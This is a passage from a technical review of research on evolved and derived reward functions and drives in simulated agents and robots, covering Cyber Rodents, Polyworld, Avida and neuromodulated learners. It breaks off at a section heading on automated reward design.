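Populations that learned with a fixed reward lasted longer but still died out, because the Ents only became better at collecting coins. When the reward could change, its weight for coins fell to about 0.03 or 0.04 in the surviving populations, and the Ents left many coins on the ground. When body traits could evolve as well, populations died out if coins increased quickly. Bailey suggests that harmful combinations of traits reduced the population before its rewards could adjust.

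Bailey also gave the coins direct effects on energy and reproduction. When the coins were beneficial, the weight for coins rose to its maximum of 1 and the weight for ordinary food fell. When they were mildly poisonous, the weight for coins fell almost to zero and 9 of 12 populations survived. None of the 12 populations survived a stronger poison whose supply increased faster. In another test, Ents that had never encountered coins learned to collect beneficial ones but mostly ignored useless ones.

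These tests show that changing the reward can save a population when changing only its behaviour cannot. They do not show that revising rewards from experience works better than random mutation, because the reward weights stayed fixed in all the comparison groups. A fairer test would include a group whose weights mutate at random, as in Kanagawa and Doya's worlds.

All Ents also share a single policy, which learns from the experience of every Ent. An Ent does not observe its own reward weights, so two Ents with different weights behave the same way in the same situation. A lower weight for coins therefore gives a child no advantage over its neighbours and only slightly changes what the shared policy learns. Bailey compares the process to a majority vote, which describes it better than natural selection between individuals with different drives.

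Bailey argues that even a complete record of the evolved weights would not reveal why they helped a population survive. He imagines Ents whose reward for eating rises to its maximum while all their other rewards fall. The same weights could evolve because food itself matters most, or because heavy eating helps mainly by starving a rival species that would otherwise take up space.

### Rewards derived from survival

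Other researchers skip the search for a reward and derive one directly from survival or reproduction. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, starts from the probability that an agent stays alive for a given number of steps. To survive a whole period, the agent must survive every step in it, so its overall chance is the product of its chances at each step. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum, not a product, but taking logarithms turns one into the other. The reward for each step is therefore

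r = log p(s)

where p(s) is the probability of surviving the next step from state s. The reward is 0 when survival is certain and becomes more negative as the danger increases.

In Yoshida's experiment, an agent on a three-by-three grid had to keep its battery charged. Its chance of surviving each step was highest when the battery level E was 60, and fell on either side according to exp(−(E − 60)²/1000). The reward was the logarithm of the chance of survival, so the agent received a penalty of (E − 60)²/1000, which grew with the square of the distance from 60. This is a homeostatic drive like those in Hull's theory, but Yoshida derived it from the risk of death. Eating a harmful object halved the chance of survival, which added log 0.5, or about −0.69, to the reward. The agent learned to survive using these rewards.

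The method has two limitations. First, the agent, or the body that supplies its reward, must already have the probability of surviving each step. Here the experimenter wrote that probability, including the ideal level of 60. Second, the learner maximises the average logarithm of its survival probability, which is only a lower bound on the logarithm of the average probability. Suppose one policy always gives a 50% chance of survival, while another gives 90% half the time and 20% the other half. The second has the better overall chance, 55%, but the learner chooses the first because its average logarithm is higher (−0.69 compared with −0.86).

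Survival is also only part of fitness. *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (2026) uses a hand-written reward that combines the change in an agent's energy with a bonus for giving birth and a penalty for starving. This reward still differs from fitness, because the bonus can encourage agents to reproduce when more births would harm the population.

### Rewards derived from shared genes

In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, an agent's reward at each step is the sum of the fractions of genes it shares with every living agent, including itself. An agent with nine living clones and no other relatives would receive 10. When an agent dies, it receives a final reward for the copies of its genes that will survive it, with later copies counting for less.

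The researchers tested this reward in a grid world where agents gather food, attack one another and reproduce. At first, the agents learned to survive and to attack every agent they met. Once they began reproducing, they killed many of their relatives, but later they learned to recognise and spare them. Eventually, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill them and take their food, which shortened the average life but increased the population. The agents learned this sacrifice without a specific reward for it, because their reward depended on their genes surviving in other bodies.

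In a comparison with CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary algorithm, the agents with the gene-based reward formed larger populations and drove the CMA-ES agents extinct when the two shared a world. CMA-ES searched for policies directly, so the comparison does not test a gene-based reward against an evolved one. CMA-ES was also not designed for worlds in which several populations adapt to one another.

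Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, add other agents' payoffs to an agent's own, weighted by the fraction of genes they share. They tested this in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which cooperating costs a player c and gives its partner b. If the players share a fraction h of their genes, cooperating changes a player's reward by

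hb − c

Biologists use Hamilton's rule to explain why animals help their relatives. Under this rule, cooperation is favoured when hb is greater than c, where h is the genetic similarity between two agents, b is the benefit to the one being helped, and c is the cost to the helper. In a network of 64 agents that could recognise one another, agents learned to cooperate with partners similar enough to satisfy the rule. When agents could not tell their partners apart, they cooperated more if most of their partners were close relatives.

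The first result mainly confirms that the agents learned what their reward implied, because that reward already included the weighting by genes. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, evolution had to produce the altruistic reward. Rosseau and colleagues also propose rewards for keeping genotypes alive and for making more copies of them, but have not yet tested these in populations where agents are born and die.

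### What the search adds

A reward derived from genes or survival avoids the computationally intensive outer search. Each of Kanagawa and Doya's predator runs took about 40 hours on a powerful graphics processor. A derived reward also stays tied to its target when the world changes, whereas an evolved reward can take many generations to catch up. But a derived reward requires information that animals rarely have, such as their exact chance of dying or a full list of everyone's genes. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that its reward is possible only in a simulation.

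A reward that matches fitness can also be hard to learn from, especially for agents with short lives or limited senses. This problem arose with the gene-based reward, so several experiments, including the one in which old agents sacrificed themselves, used a version with more frequent feedback to speed up learning. Selection can produce rewards that suit such limits and depend only on what an agent can sense. Kanagawa and Doya's reward for movement may be an example.

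To measure this advantage, researchers could put agents with evolved rewards and agents with gene-based rewards in the same world, with the same senses and learning algorithm. If short-lived agents did better with evolved rewards and long-lived ones did equally well with either, the advantage of evolved rewards would be that they compensate for limited time to learn.

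## Robots with evolved rewards and drives

Kanagawa and Doya's simulated worlds grew out of earlier work with robots. In the early 2000s, Kenji Doya's group in Japan built small mobile robots called Cyber Rodents to study how emotions and rewards could have evolved. Doya argued that feelings such as hunger and pain help an animal survive, while others, such as sexual desire, help it reproduce. The robots therefore had to find their own energy and pass on their program settings.

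### The Cyber Rodents

A Cyber Rodent is a two-wheeled robot that is 22 centimetres long and weighs 1.75 kilograms. It has a camera, distance sensors and a magnetic jaw that latches onto battery packs so it can recharge from them. Two robots can exchange "genes", numbers that their programs use as settings, through an infrared port. Robots cannot build other robots, so a birth consists of loading a new set of numbers into an existing body.

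In an early experiment, the genes set how fast a robot learned and how much it explored at random, but the reward was still written by hand. Each robot received a reward for catching a battery pack, and the robots that caught the most passed on their genes. This evolution ran in simulation, and the settings it produced also helped real robots learn.

*Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (Elfwing, 2007) describes the method that the group later developed. In embodied evolution, robots evaluate, select and reproduce among themselves, with no central program ranking them. Watson, Ficici and Pollack introduced the idea in 2002 with eight small robots that evolved to move towards a light. These robots broadcast their genes to any robot nearby, with successful ones doing so more often, and drew power from an electrified floor. Elfwing wanted Cyber Rodents to search for both batteries and partners,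 since animals have to find their own food and mates.

### Many virtual agents in a few bodies

The project had only four Cyber Rodents, far too few for a population, so Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2007) had each robot host many virtual agents that took turns controlling it. They describe the method in *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, which appeared in a journal in 2011.

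*Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies* (Elfwing and Doya, 2014) describes a later experiment with the same method. Each of four robots hosted 20 agents. An agent controlled its robot for three turns of 400 time steps each, a total of 288 seconds, and died early if its energy ran out. To mate, two robots had to face each other at close range and exchange genes. Each agent then had a chance of producing two offspring, and this chance rose in proportion to its energy. At the end of a generation, the program filled each robot with 20 agents drawn at random from the offspring born there. The program never calculated a fitness score, but agents that mated often and kept their energy high had more offspring in the draw.

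Each agent had 51 genes:

- 42 genes set shaping rewards, which guided the agent as it learned to forage, to wait for a partner and to mate.
- Five genes set the weights of a small network that chose between foraging and mating at each step.
- Four genes set learning parameters, such as how randomly the agent chose its actions.

The researchers fixed the main rewards by hand, at 1 each for catching a battery and mating successfully. The evolved rewards were potential-based, so they could reward an agent slightly for each step towards a battery without changing which behaviour was best.

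The evolved rewards seem to have helped more with mating than with foraging. *Toward evolutionary and developmental intelligence* (Doya and Taniguchi, 2019) plots the reward functions that evolved over 40 simulated generations for the sight of a battery and of another robot's face. The plot labels suggest that the average time per mating fell from 130 steps to 56, while the time per battery fell only from 40 to about 35. An agent without guidance would rarely mate by accident, because a partner moves and has to turn round, whereas a battery stays still. In Elfwing and Doya's later runs, each one-step reduction in the time needed to mate was associated with roughly one more offspring.

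As the shaping rewards improved, agents also had less need for the methods that learners normally use to cope with rare rewards. Evolution quickly reduced random action to zero, and agents that mated more often had lower values of a parameter that spreads credit for a reward back over earlier steps. Elfwing attributes both changes to the shaping rewards, which give the agent immediate feedback on whether a move was useful. Short lives may also have contributed to the loss of random action, because an agent with less than five minutes to live has little time for random moves.

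Elfwing and colleagues transferred the best simulated solutions to two real robots, which learned to forage and mate about as well as the simulated robots. This shows that rewards evolved in simulation worked on real robots. In Elfwing and Doya's experiment, each generation would take 96 minutes on real robots, so a run of 1,000 generations would take 67 days nonstop, and their 70 runs almost 13 years.

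In an earlier version of the method, evolution ran for 40 generations in simulation and then for about ten more on three real robots, whose average fitness rose significantly. The agents had learned their basic behaviours in advance, so evolution changed only how they chose between those behaviours and how long they recharged.

### Choosing between food and a mate

The five genes for choosing a behaviour form a drive rather than a reward. Their network receives the agent's energy and the distances to the nearest battery, tail-lamp and face. A strong weight on energy makes the agent forage when hungry and look for a partner when well fed, regardless of what it has learned about how to do either.

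Elfwing and Doya found that agents differed most when they could see both a battery and the tail-lamp of a robot facing away. Some agents, called foragers, always went for the battery. Others, called trackers, followed the tail-lamp if they had enough energy and waited for the other robot to turn round. Of the 70 populations, 33 consisted mainly of foragers, 28 mainly of trackers, and nine contained distinct groups of both. The supply of batteries varied fourfold between runs but had no detectable effect on which strategy evolved.

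The researchers varied the proportions of foragers and trackers in the clearest mixed population. Foragers had more offspring than trackers when they made up less than about a quarter of the population, and fewer when they were more common, so neither type can fully replace the other. A rare forager benefits because the trackers around it wait and adjust their positions to meet it. A population of foragers alone averaged about 16 offspring per agent, compared with about 20 for trackers alone or for the stable mixture.

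The result shows two different settings of the same drive persisting side by side in one environment, which the single-agent searches could not have shown. In that environment, no single balance between hunger and mating is best. OIST's *Look Who's Evolving Now*, a news item from the institute where Elfwing and Doya worked, describes the study as using a colony of robots, but all the evolution took place in simulation.

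### Evolved rewards within fixed limits

Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, ran both learning and evolution on real robots. Three Cyber Rodents shared a six-by-five-metre field containing battery packs and four obstacles. The researchers fixed "extrinsic" rewards for avoiding collisions, recharging and mating, while evolution set "intrinsic" rewards for seeing battery packs and other robots.

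The two kinds of reward were not simply added together. In Uchibe and Doya, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards*, the learner solves this problem:

maximise g₁(θ), subject to gᵢ(θ) ≥ Gᵢ for each extrinsic reward i

Here θ is the set of numbers that defines the policy, g₁ is the average intrinsic reward per step, gᵢ is the average of an extrinsic reward, and Gᵢ is the minimum the experimenter chooses for that average. While all the extrinsic averages are above their minimums, the learner changes its policy in the direction that increases the intrinsic reward. If an extrinsic average reaches or falls below its minimum, the learner removes the part of the change that affects this average and adds a correction to raise it.

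Changing the minimum changed which objects a simulated arm learned to touch, even though its intrinsic reward stayed the same. That reward encouraged the arm to touch any of four objects, while an extrinsic reward penalised touching a star and favoured touching a square. With a minimum of 0, the arm learned to avoid the star after about 1,000 attempts. With a minimum of 0.5, it gradually stopped touching everything except the square.

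On the real robots, all three learned to forage after about 130 minutes and then caught enough batteries to keep running. They evolved intrinsic rewards that encouraged them to approach batteries and one another. When the researchers removed the constraints, a robot with only its intrinsic reward just wandered around.

In Elfwing's design, evolved rewards help the agent reach a goal set by hand-written rewards. Uchibe and Doya instead made the evolved reward the goal and used the hand-written ones as constraints. The evolved reward can therefore change which behaviour is best, but only among behaviours that meet those constraints. In a preliminary study, Uchibe and Doya (2007) also let agents mate only if they met some of the constraints, so the same human choices affected both what the agents learned and whether they reproduced.

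The wandering robot's intrinsic rewards evolved alongside constraints that already made the robots recharge, so there was little selection pressure for the rewards to encourage recharging too. The result therefore does not prove that evolution cannot produce a reward that keeps a robot alive. Kanagawa and Doya's agents had no such constraints, and they evolved a reward for eating from almost nothing.

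### Rewards for practising skills

Some robots need rewards that prepare them for tasks they have not yet encountered. In earlier designs, a programmer chose the "salient events", such as a light coming on, that the robot should learn to cause. *Evolving internal reinforcers for an intrinsically motivated reinforcement-learning robot* (Schembri, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2007) uses evolution to find these events instead. The evolved reinforcers reward a simulated robot during its childhood as it learns basic skills, which it can later combine to solve several tasks. The robot's neural networks take in continuous, noisy sensor readings rather than the numbered squares of a grid world.

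In the boxes experiment, the agent later used exactly the skill it had practised, but a robot that has to combine skills needs rewards for behaviour that may not solve any of its tasks by itself. Schembri and colleagues also began to explore a reward for learning progress, which would favour practising whichever skill is improving. In another paper that year, *Evolving childhood's length and learning parameters*, Schembri, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2007) let evolution set how long childhood lasted. People still chose the tasks, so these reinforcers are general only across the range of tasks the experimenters had in mind.

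### Hand-set and evolved drives in the same robot

Few researchers have compared a hand-set drive with an evolved version of it. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, did so with the e-puck robots whose hunger weights appeared at the start of this account. Two simulated e-pucks search a one-metre square for a patch of food, which they can detect only by driving over it. They can send each other a simple signal. Fitness is the fraction of a 60-second trial that a robot spends on the food, averaged over both robots.

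A selection system compares three channels at every step. One explores with random turns, one steers away from obstacles, and the third is a neural network whose weights evolve. The system adds up weighted inputs for each channel, including hunger and nearby obstacles, and gives control to the channel with the highest total. In one version, Montes-Gonzalez set these weights by hand. In another, they evolved together with the network, starting close to the hand-set values. The main results were:

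| Setting | Hand-set | Evolved, run 1 | Evolved, run 2 | Evolved, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hunger on exploring | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| Effect of obstacles on avoiding | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Effect of obstacles on the network | −0.3 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| Fitness in 100 new trials | 0.257 | 0.362 | 0.356 | 0.369 |

The robots with evolved settings spent about six more seconds of each minute on the food. A second hand-set version, with an added reflex that stopped the robot on food, came closer to the evolved robots, at 0.336. Evolution weakened the built-in drives in every run, and the network did far better without the drives and the selection system, averaging 0.587 over three runs.

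Montes-Gonzalez points out that the avoidance reflex treats the other robot as an obstacle just when the two should share the food. This was probably not the main problem, since robots with hand-set weights left the food 46 times and avoidance came before only 5 of those. The built-in channels also took control about a third of the time, mostly when the robots were away from the food, and interrupted the network's search.

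These runs don't show whether the hunger weight caused the gain from 0.257 to 0.362, because evolution changed 17 selection settings and the whole network together, and only one run used the hand-set weights. The three evolved runs had very different hunger weights but almost the same fitness, so the exact value may hardly matter, as with the bonus in the three-cell corridor. The network also receives hunger as an input, so a robot with a negative weight could still respond to hunger by searching for food. Resetting only the hunger weight to 0.6 in an evolved robot would show what this drive contributes.

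The comparison also puts the hand-set drives at a disadvantage, because they suit a robot working alone. An engineer tuning them for this task might well have weakened them too. The experiment therefore supports using evolution to correct a poorly chosen drive, but does not show that an evolved drive is better than a well-engineered one.

### What a body adds

A physical robot faces penalties that nobody has to write into its reward function. Even in Elfwing and Doya's simulation, a few agents spent their lives stuck in a corner and never caught a battery. MIT Technology Review reported on a Cyber Rodent in Doya's laboratory that sat still. Doya called it lazy and said it did not expend energy to get a reward. Such a robot drains its battery even if its program has no penalty for resting.

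When Montes-Gonzalez tripled the noise in the simulated e-pucks' sensors or disturbed their motors, performance changed by less than 15%. A larger arena reduced performance by up to 45%. No physical e-puck has yet run the evolved controllers. The simulated robot's speed closely matches that of a standard e-puck model, which is also simulated.

Even in physical robots, the life cycle is simulated. An e-puck's hunger is a counter, and nothing happens to the robot when the counter reaches its maximum. The virtual agents in a Cyber Rodent share one battery, so each agent's energy is also a number in software, and when it reaches zero, the next agent takes control of the robot. Researchers set how much energy a battery pack provides, how much a newborn receives and how energy affects the chance of offspring. Elfwing names keeping the real batteries charged as one of the two biggest obstacles to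 running the full method on robots. The simplest solution, according to Elfwing, would be to program the recharging in advance, but Elfwing considered this a poor substitute because such a robot is supposed to learn or evolve the ability to maintain its own energy.

Doya's group later built two-wheeled smartphone robots that recharge at wireless stations and reproduce by showing each other QR codes. According to OIST's *Adaptive Systems Group*, the group is redesigning them to run more reliably and manage energy better. It now studies the evolution of rewards mainly in simulation, where populations can be large and agents can be born and die without anyone building or repairing them.

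## Polyworld and Avida: evolution without a reward signal

Most of the robots and simulated animals described so far learn from a reward, either one that a person wrote or one whose weights they inherit. The organisms in Polyworld and Avida, two long-running artificial-life systems, have no such reward. Selection still produced organisms that seek food, retreat from empty ground and occasionally learn from a mistake. Without reward weights to inspect, it is harder to tell whether these organisms have drives.

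### Polyworld

Larry Yaeger, then at Apple Computer, introduced Polyworld in 1994 in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*. The world is a flat plane on which food grows. Each organism's neural network receives the strip of coloured pixels the organism sees, its current energy and a random number. Seven output neurons control eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, the width of the organism's view and the brightness of its front.

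Every action uses energy, and so do the neurons and their connections. An organism eats if it overlaps a piece of food while its eating neuron is active enough. Two organisms reproduce if they overlap while both their mating neurons are active, and each parent gives the child some of its energy. An attack requires only the attacker's fighting neuron to be active. It drains the victim's health, and the victim turns into food if its health reaches zero.

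Some genes set the organism's size, strength, top speed and lifespan. Most describe its neural network: how many groups of neurons it has, how many neurons in each group excite others and how many inhibit them, how densely the groups connect, and how fast those connections learn. The strengths of individual connections start at random, rather than being set by genes, and change while the unborn organism's network processes random noise. About 2,100 genes can describe a network of up to 185 neurons. An early version that listed every connection needed 40,000 genes for 200 neurons.

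After birth, the connections change by Hebbian learning, a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb:

Δs = η (a_post − 0.5)(a_pre − 0.5)

Here s is the strength of a connection, η is its inherited learning rate, and a_pre and a_post are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons, between 0 and 1. If η is 0.1 and both activities are 0.9, the connection strengthens by 0.016. If one activity is 0.9 and the other 0.1, it weakens by the same amount.

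The learning rule has no term for success. The same two neural activities produce the same change in connection strength whether the organism has just eaten or just been attacked. A meal can affect learning indirectly by raising the energy input, but nothing marks the resulting change as good or bad.

### Joggers, cannibals and foragers

While a population could not sustain itself, the program could breed new organisms from those that scored highest on a hand-written fitness function, which gave credit for eating, mating, moving, living a full lifespan and dying with energy in reserve. Once births kept up with deaths, the score no longer affected selection. Some populations could sustain themselves without the fitness function from the start, while others never became self-sustaining.

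Yaeger named several types that appeared in successful runs. "Frenetic joggers" ran straight ahead at full speed with their eating and mating neurons always on. Their world had no barriers and wrapped around at the edges, so they met enough food and mates by chance. "Edge runners" circled the border of the world, where they found mates and the remains of other runners. "Dervishes" evolved where the edges were deadly, and their constant turning kept them from falling off.

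"Indolent cannibals" stayed close to their parents and offspring, and mated with, killed and ate one another. They were most common in early versions of Polyworld, in which newborns received energy without their parents losing any. Such groups still appeared when Yaeger stopped dead organisms from turning into food, so he concluded that the main benefit of staying together was a ready supply of mates rather than food.

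Some organisms showed more complex behaviour. They sped up or fought back when attacked, slowed down on reaching food, circled it, or followed one another. Yaeger saw circling and following only in his most recent simulation and had not yet analysed the networks responsible. These behaviours can evolve in Polyworld, but his observations do not establish how often they do.

### Selection or drift

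A trait can become common in such a world without selection having favoured it. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, found a way to check this for the complexity of neural activity, which they measured as

C(X) = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | X − xᵢ)

H(X) is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the whole network's activity. Each term in the sum is the entropy that remains in one neuron once the activity of all the others is known. Two neurons that switch on and off at random but always together have a total entropy of 1 bit, and none remains in either once the other is known, so C is 1. Two that switch independently have a total entropy of 2 bits, all of which remains, so C is 0. Two that never change have no entropy, so C is again 0. Complexity is therefore high when neurons vary a lot but depend on one another.

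The researchers ran ten pairs of simulations for 30,000 steps each. One simulation in each pair ran normally. In the other, births and deaths happened at the same times as in the first, but the program chose at random which organisms reproduced and which died. Behaviour therefore had no effect on survival or reproduction, though mutation continued at a similar rate.

For about the first 4,000 steps, complexity rose faster with selection than without it. Complexity under selection then levelled off, and by step 7,000 it was higher in the randomly drifting populations. The averages were about 0.275 with selection and 0.33 without. Yaeger and colleagues conclude that selection favoured more complexity while the population was struggling to sustain itself, then held complexity steady once the organisms were good enough. When they selected directly for complexity, it reached about 0.9, but the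 organisms just spun round. *Evolutionary Selection Of Network Structure And Function* (2010) also reports that complexity grew while behaviour was adapting to the environment.

The same method could test whether selection produced a suspected drive. If organisms became just as responsive to their own energy level when the ones that reproduced and died were chosen at random, selection would not be needed to explain that responsiveness. Kanagawa and Doya ran a similar control, in which their reward weights changed through mutation alone.

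Yaeger and colleagues began with organisms that already tended to run towards green, the colour of food, and away from red, the colour of an organism that is fighting. These founders could not sustain their numbers, so evolution had to improve on them. But any attraction to food in their descendants may have come partly from the designers.

### Avida and the bonus for logic tasks

The organisms in Avida are computer programs that copy themselves. Avida grew out of Thomas Ray's Tierra, in which self-copying programs competed for memory and evolved parasites and shorter genomes. Chris Adami wanted such programs to also evolve solutions to mathematical problems, and he began developing Avida with Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown in 1993. Adami and Brown (1994) used Avida to breed programs with simple computational abilities in *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*.

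In *Avida*, Ofria and Wilke describe a system of self-copying computer programs. Each program's genome is a sequence of instructions, typically 50 to 1,000 long, drawn from a set of 26. The program allocates memory, copies its genome there one instruction at a time, and then divides. Mutations occur because copying sometimes inserts a random instruction instead of the right one. The offspring takes a position in a world of fixed size, usually by replacing another program, so a lineage spreads by copying itself faster than its competitors.

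Each program also has a number called its merit, which sets how fast it runs. A program with twice the merit of another executes twice as many instructions in the same time. The experimenter lists tasks that raise merit, usually logic operations on numbers the program reads in and writes out. Suppose a program needs 189 instructions to make one copy, and a mutant uses 11 more to perform a task that doubles its merit. The mutant needs 200 instructions per copy but runs twice as fast, so it reproduces 1.89 times as often.

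The program does not learn from this bonus, although papers on Avida call it a reward. When the program completes a task, Avida puts no number into its memory to show that it succeeded. The bonus takes effect only when the program divides, because that is when Avida updates merit. The parent and offspring then both start with the new merit, and Avida clears the parent's working memory at the same moment. Ofria and Wilke explain that this delay stops mutants from performing tasks endlessly without dividing. An immediate bonus would not be a learning signal either, since it would only make the program run faster.

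Merit is therefore part of selection, like the count of meals in Singh and colleagues' experiments. The experimenter's list of rewarded tasks strongly affects what evolves, as Lenski, Ofria and colleagues showed in 2003 in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. They studied a task called EQU, in which a program compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. When simpler tasks also earned bonuses, which multiplied merit by 2 for the easiest and by up to 16 for harder ones, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When only EQU earned a bonus, it evolved in none of 50. All 23 solutions were different, so the experimenters determined which tasks earned bonuses but not how the programs performed them.

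### How learning evolved in Avida

Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, replaced the logic tasks with trails of nutrients. Every organism began at the start of one of four trails. Its score was the number of new nutrient squares it visited, minus its visits to empty squares, divided by the number of nutrients on the trail. The organism could not sense this score, which determined how fast its offspring's code would run.

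The ancestor could only reproduce. Mutations could add instructions for sensing the current square, turning by 45 degrees, and stepping forward or back. The readings for empty squares and for nutrient squares on straight stretches were fixed, but the readings that meant "turn left" and "turn right" were random numbers between 1 and 100, chosen anew for each life, so no organism could inherit knowledge of what they meant.

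An organism could manage without learning. In a strategy Pontes and colleagues call error recovery, it always turned right at a turn cue. If this took it to an empty square, it stepped back and turned left, then made the same mistake at the next left turn. Organisms using this strategy typically scored 78% to 84%.

A learning organism also started by guessing. If the number for "left" was 57 in its lifetime, it might sense 57, turn right and land on an empty square. It would then step back, turn left and store 57 in memory. From then on it would turn left whenever it sensed 57 and right at the other turn cue, without further errors. The researchers call this one-time learning imprinting, and organisms that did it typically scored 97% to 99%.

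The researchers ran 50 populations with each of four sets of trails, which differed in how predictably they began:

| Start of the trail | Populations that completed the trail | By imprinting | By error recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn always right | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| First turn always left, second always right | 13 | 5 | 7 |
| Length of the first straight stretch predicts the first turn | 23 | 3 | 20 |
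| First turns unpredictable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One more population completed the trail with a mixed strategy. Three others evolved imprinting but did not reach the end, so learning evolved in 14 of the 200 populations (7%). In a second experiment, the two turn cues swapped meanings near the end of each trail. Of 900 populations, 18 evolved some ability to relearn the cues, and ten of these could relearn them any number of times.

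On trails where the first turns were unpredictable, no organism got past the first turn. These trails also had cues worth learning, so learning did not evolve just because it would have been useful. Pontes and colleagues conclude that organisms first need stretches of trail they can follow by inherited reflexes, where the components of learning can evolve.

Those components appeared in much the same order in all 21 lineages the researchers traced. Organisms first moved, then sensed, then navigated by reflex, and then learned. In every lineage that learned by stepping off the trail, error recovery came first. The last step could be very small. In one lineage, a single mutation made the program store the current cue after correcting an error, and its score rose from 81% to 98% in one generation. The instructions for storing a cue had already been in the genome for many generations without affecting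 the score.

Learning probably remained rare because error recovery already worked well. A short, error-prone program that executes quickly can also reproduce faster than a longer, more accurate one.

### Three criteria for an implicit drive

These organisms have no reward function to inspect, so evidence of a drive has to come from their behaviour or from how their controllers work. Under the broad definition adopted earlier, a drive is any internal state or signal that pushes behaviour towards some outcome. There are at least three ways to apply this definition.

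The most generous criterion for a drive is behaviour that favours survival. Yaeger's frenetic joggers meet it, since they ate and mated often enough to sustain their numbers for as long as the simulation ran. But a jogger runs straight ahead wherever the food is, and would run past a piece that an experimenter moved to one side of its path. It reaches food only because food is plentiful in its world, so nothing in the organism needs to push it towards food. By this criterion, almost every trait that selection preserves would count as a drive.

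A narrower criterion requires an internal variable that modulates behaviour. Yaeger's grazers, which slowed down at each patch of food, are a possible example. He describes grazing as noticing that one's energy is rising and staying put until it stops rising. If the grazers' networks worked this way, their energy level acted much like hunger, because a full organism and a depleted one would behave differently at the same patch. But the grazers may instead have slowed down in response to the food's green colour. Holding the energy input constant while a grazer crossed a patch would separate the two explanations.

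This criterion is too broad, because every Polyworld network also receives a random number, which can change what an organism does without pushing it towards anything. A variable should count as a drive only if changing it makes the organism pursue a particular outcome more or less strongly.

The strictest criterion is a signal that trains behaviour. Hebbian learning alone does not meet it, since the rule favours no outcome over another. The imprinting organisms in Avida meet it because, when one turns the wrong way, the reading from the empty square causes it to store the cue, and it does not make that mistake again. Pontes and colleagues describe this as an intrinsic value system that evolved along with the behaviour, in which the organism in effect values empty squares negatively and transfers this value to the cue that led there.

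That interpretation is reasonable, but learning changes only how the organism interprets the cue. It inherited its tendency to leave empty squares from ancestors that used error recovery. In the lineage where one mutation produced learning, parent and offspring retreated from empty squares in the same way. If a drive had to train behaviour by definition, the offspring would have a drive and the parent would not, although the push back to the trail was equally strong in both. Mollenauer's rats also suggest that a drive can affect behaviour without training it, since feeding them slowed their running before they could have learned anything new.

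A training signal is therefore good evidence of something like an implicit reward, but a drive does not require one. The restricted version of the second criterion fits the definition best, but it is also the hardest to check by observation alone, because an experimenter has to change the internal variable while keeping the surroundings the same. The error-recovery organisms are a borderline case. The reading from an empty square pushes them back to the trail, but it measures the square they occupy, not their own condition, so their response is closer to a reflex than to hunger.

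### A reward signal that evolution discarded

A lineage can also start with a reward signal and lose it. In *Breaching the Bottleneck*, Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) evolved agents that could learn both by ordinary reinforcement learning and by neuromodulation, in which parts of a network change the connections in other parts, as certain chemicals do in brains. The neuromodulation system could not receive the reward.

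Each agent had ten steps to approach a target one unit away, and at the end it received a reward of 1 minus its remaining distance. It saw the target's position in a coordinate system rotated by a random angle for each task. An inherited rule such as "move right if the target appears on the right" would therefore send it the wrong way in most tasks. The agent had 50 attempts at each task, and the target's position changed every time while the rotation stayed the same.

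The neuromodulation system adjusted connections by the rule

Δw = η β (ŵ − w)

which moves the strength w part of the way towards a target strength ŵ. Small evolved networks calculated ŵ and the two rates, η and β, from the activity of the agent's own neurons.

Arnold and colleagues evolved 100 agents for 1,500 generations and repeated the process five times, with similar results. They describe four phases in one run. Reinforcement learning appeared in generation 3, when mutation raised its learning rate above zero. In generation 5, neuromodulation began to help, though it achieved little alone. From about generation 10, agents could learn increasingly well with reinforcement learning switched off. After about generation 100, reinforcement learning contributed almost nothing, and by the end of the run it no longer changed the connections.

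The final agent scored above 0.9 within five attempts. An unevolved agent that used only reinforcement learning needed more than 3,000 attempts to become proficient. The evolved agent could be so fast because a single move gives it all the information it needs. If the agent moves by a, the target's apparent position changes by −Ra, where R is the unknown rotation. The agent knows a and sees the change, so it can work out R without waiting for a reward. In late generations, agents began their first attempt by moving in similar directions wherever the target was, then curved towards it.

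Arnold and colleagues argue that reward-driven learning acted as a catalyst because it let agents acquire useful behaviour, though slowly, until evolution produced a faster way to learn it. They call this a variant of the Baldwin effect. One way of learning replaced another, whereas in Ackley and Littman's world inborn behaviour replaced learned behaviour.

A population with neuromodulation alone stayed near zero fitness for all 1,500 generations, so the reward stage seems to have been necessary in this experiment. About half the mutations to connection weights were guided by what the parent had learned, and some trained the neuromodulation system to reproduce the parent's learning more quickly. Without reinforcement learning, parents learned little worth reproducing. Biological mutation is not guided by what parents learn, so the experiment does not show that natural selection would follow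 the same path. In Avida, learning evolved from reflexes without an earlier stage of reward-driven learning, so that stage is not always needed.

Evolution removed the reward from lifetime learning, but the reward still determined which agents reproduced, because fitness was the average reward over an agent's lifetime.

Without the signal, the final agent would keep approaching targets even if the experimenters began to penalise it for doing so, because neither way of learning could respond to the penalty. An agent from generation 3 could gradually have learned to stay away. The final agent's pursuit of the target depends on inherited connections and the inherited rules that adjust them. Its network still contains an output neuron for estimating future reward, but this neuron no longer has any function.

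## Automated reward design with populations, gradients and language models

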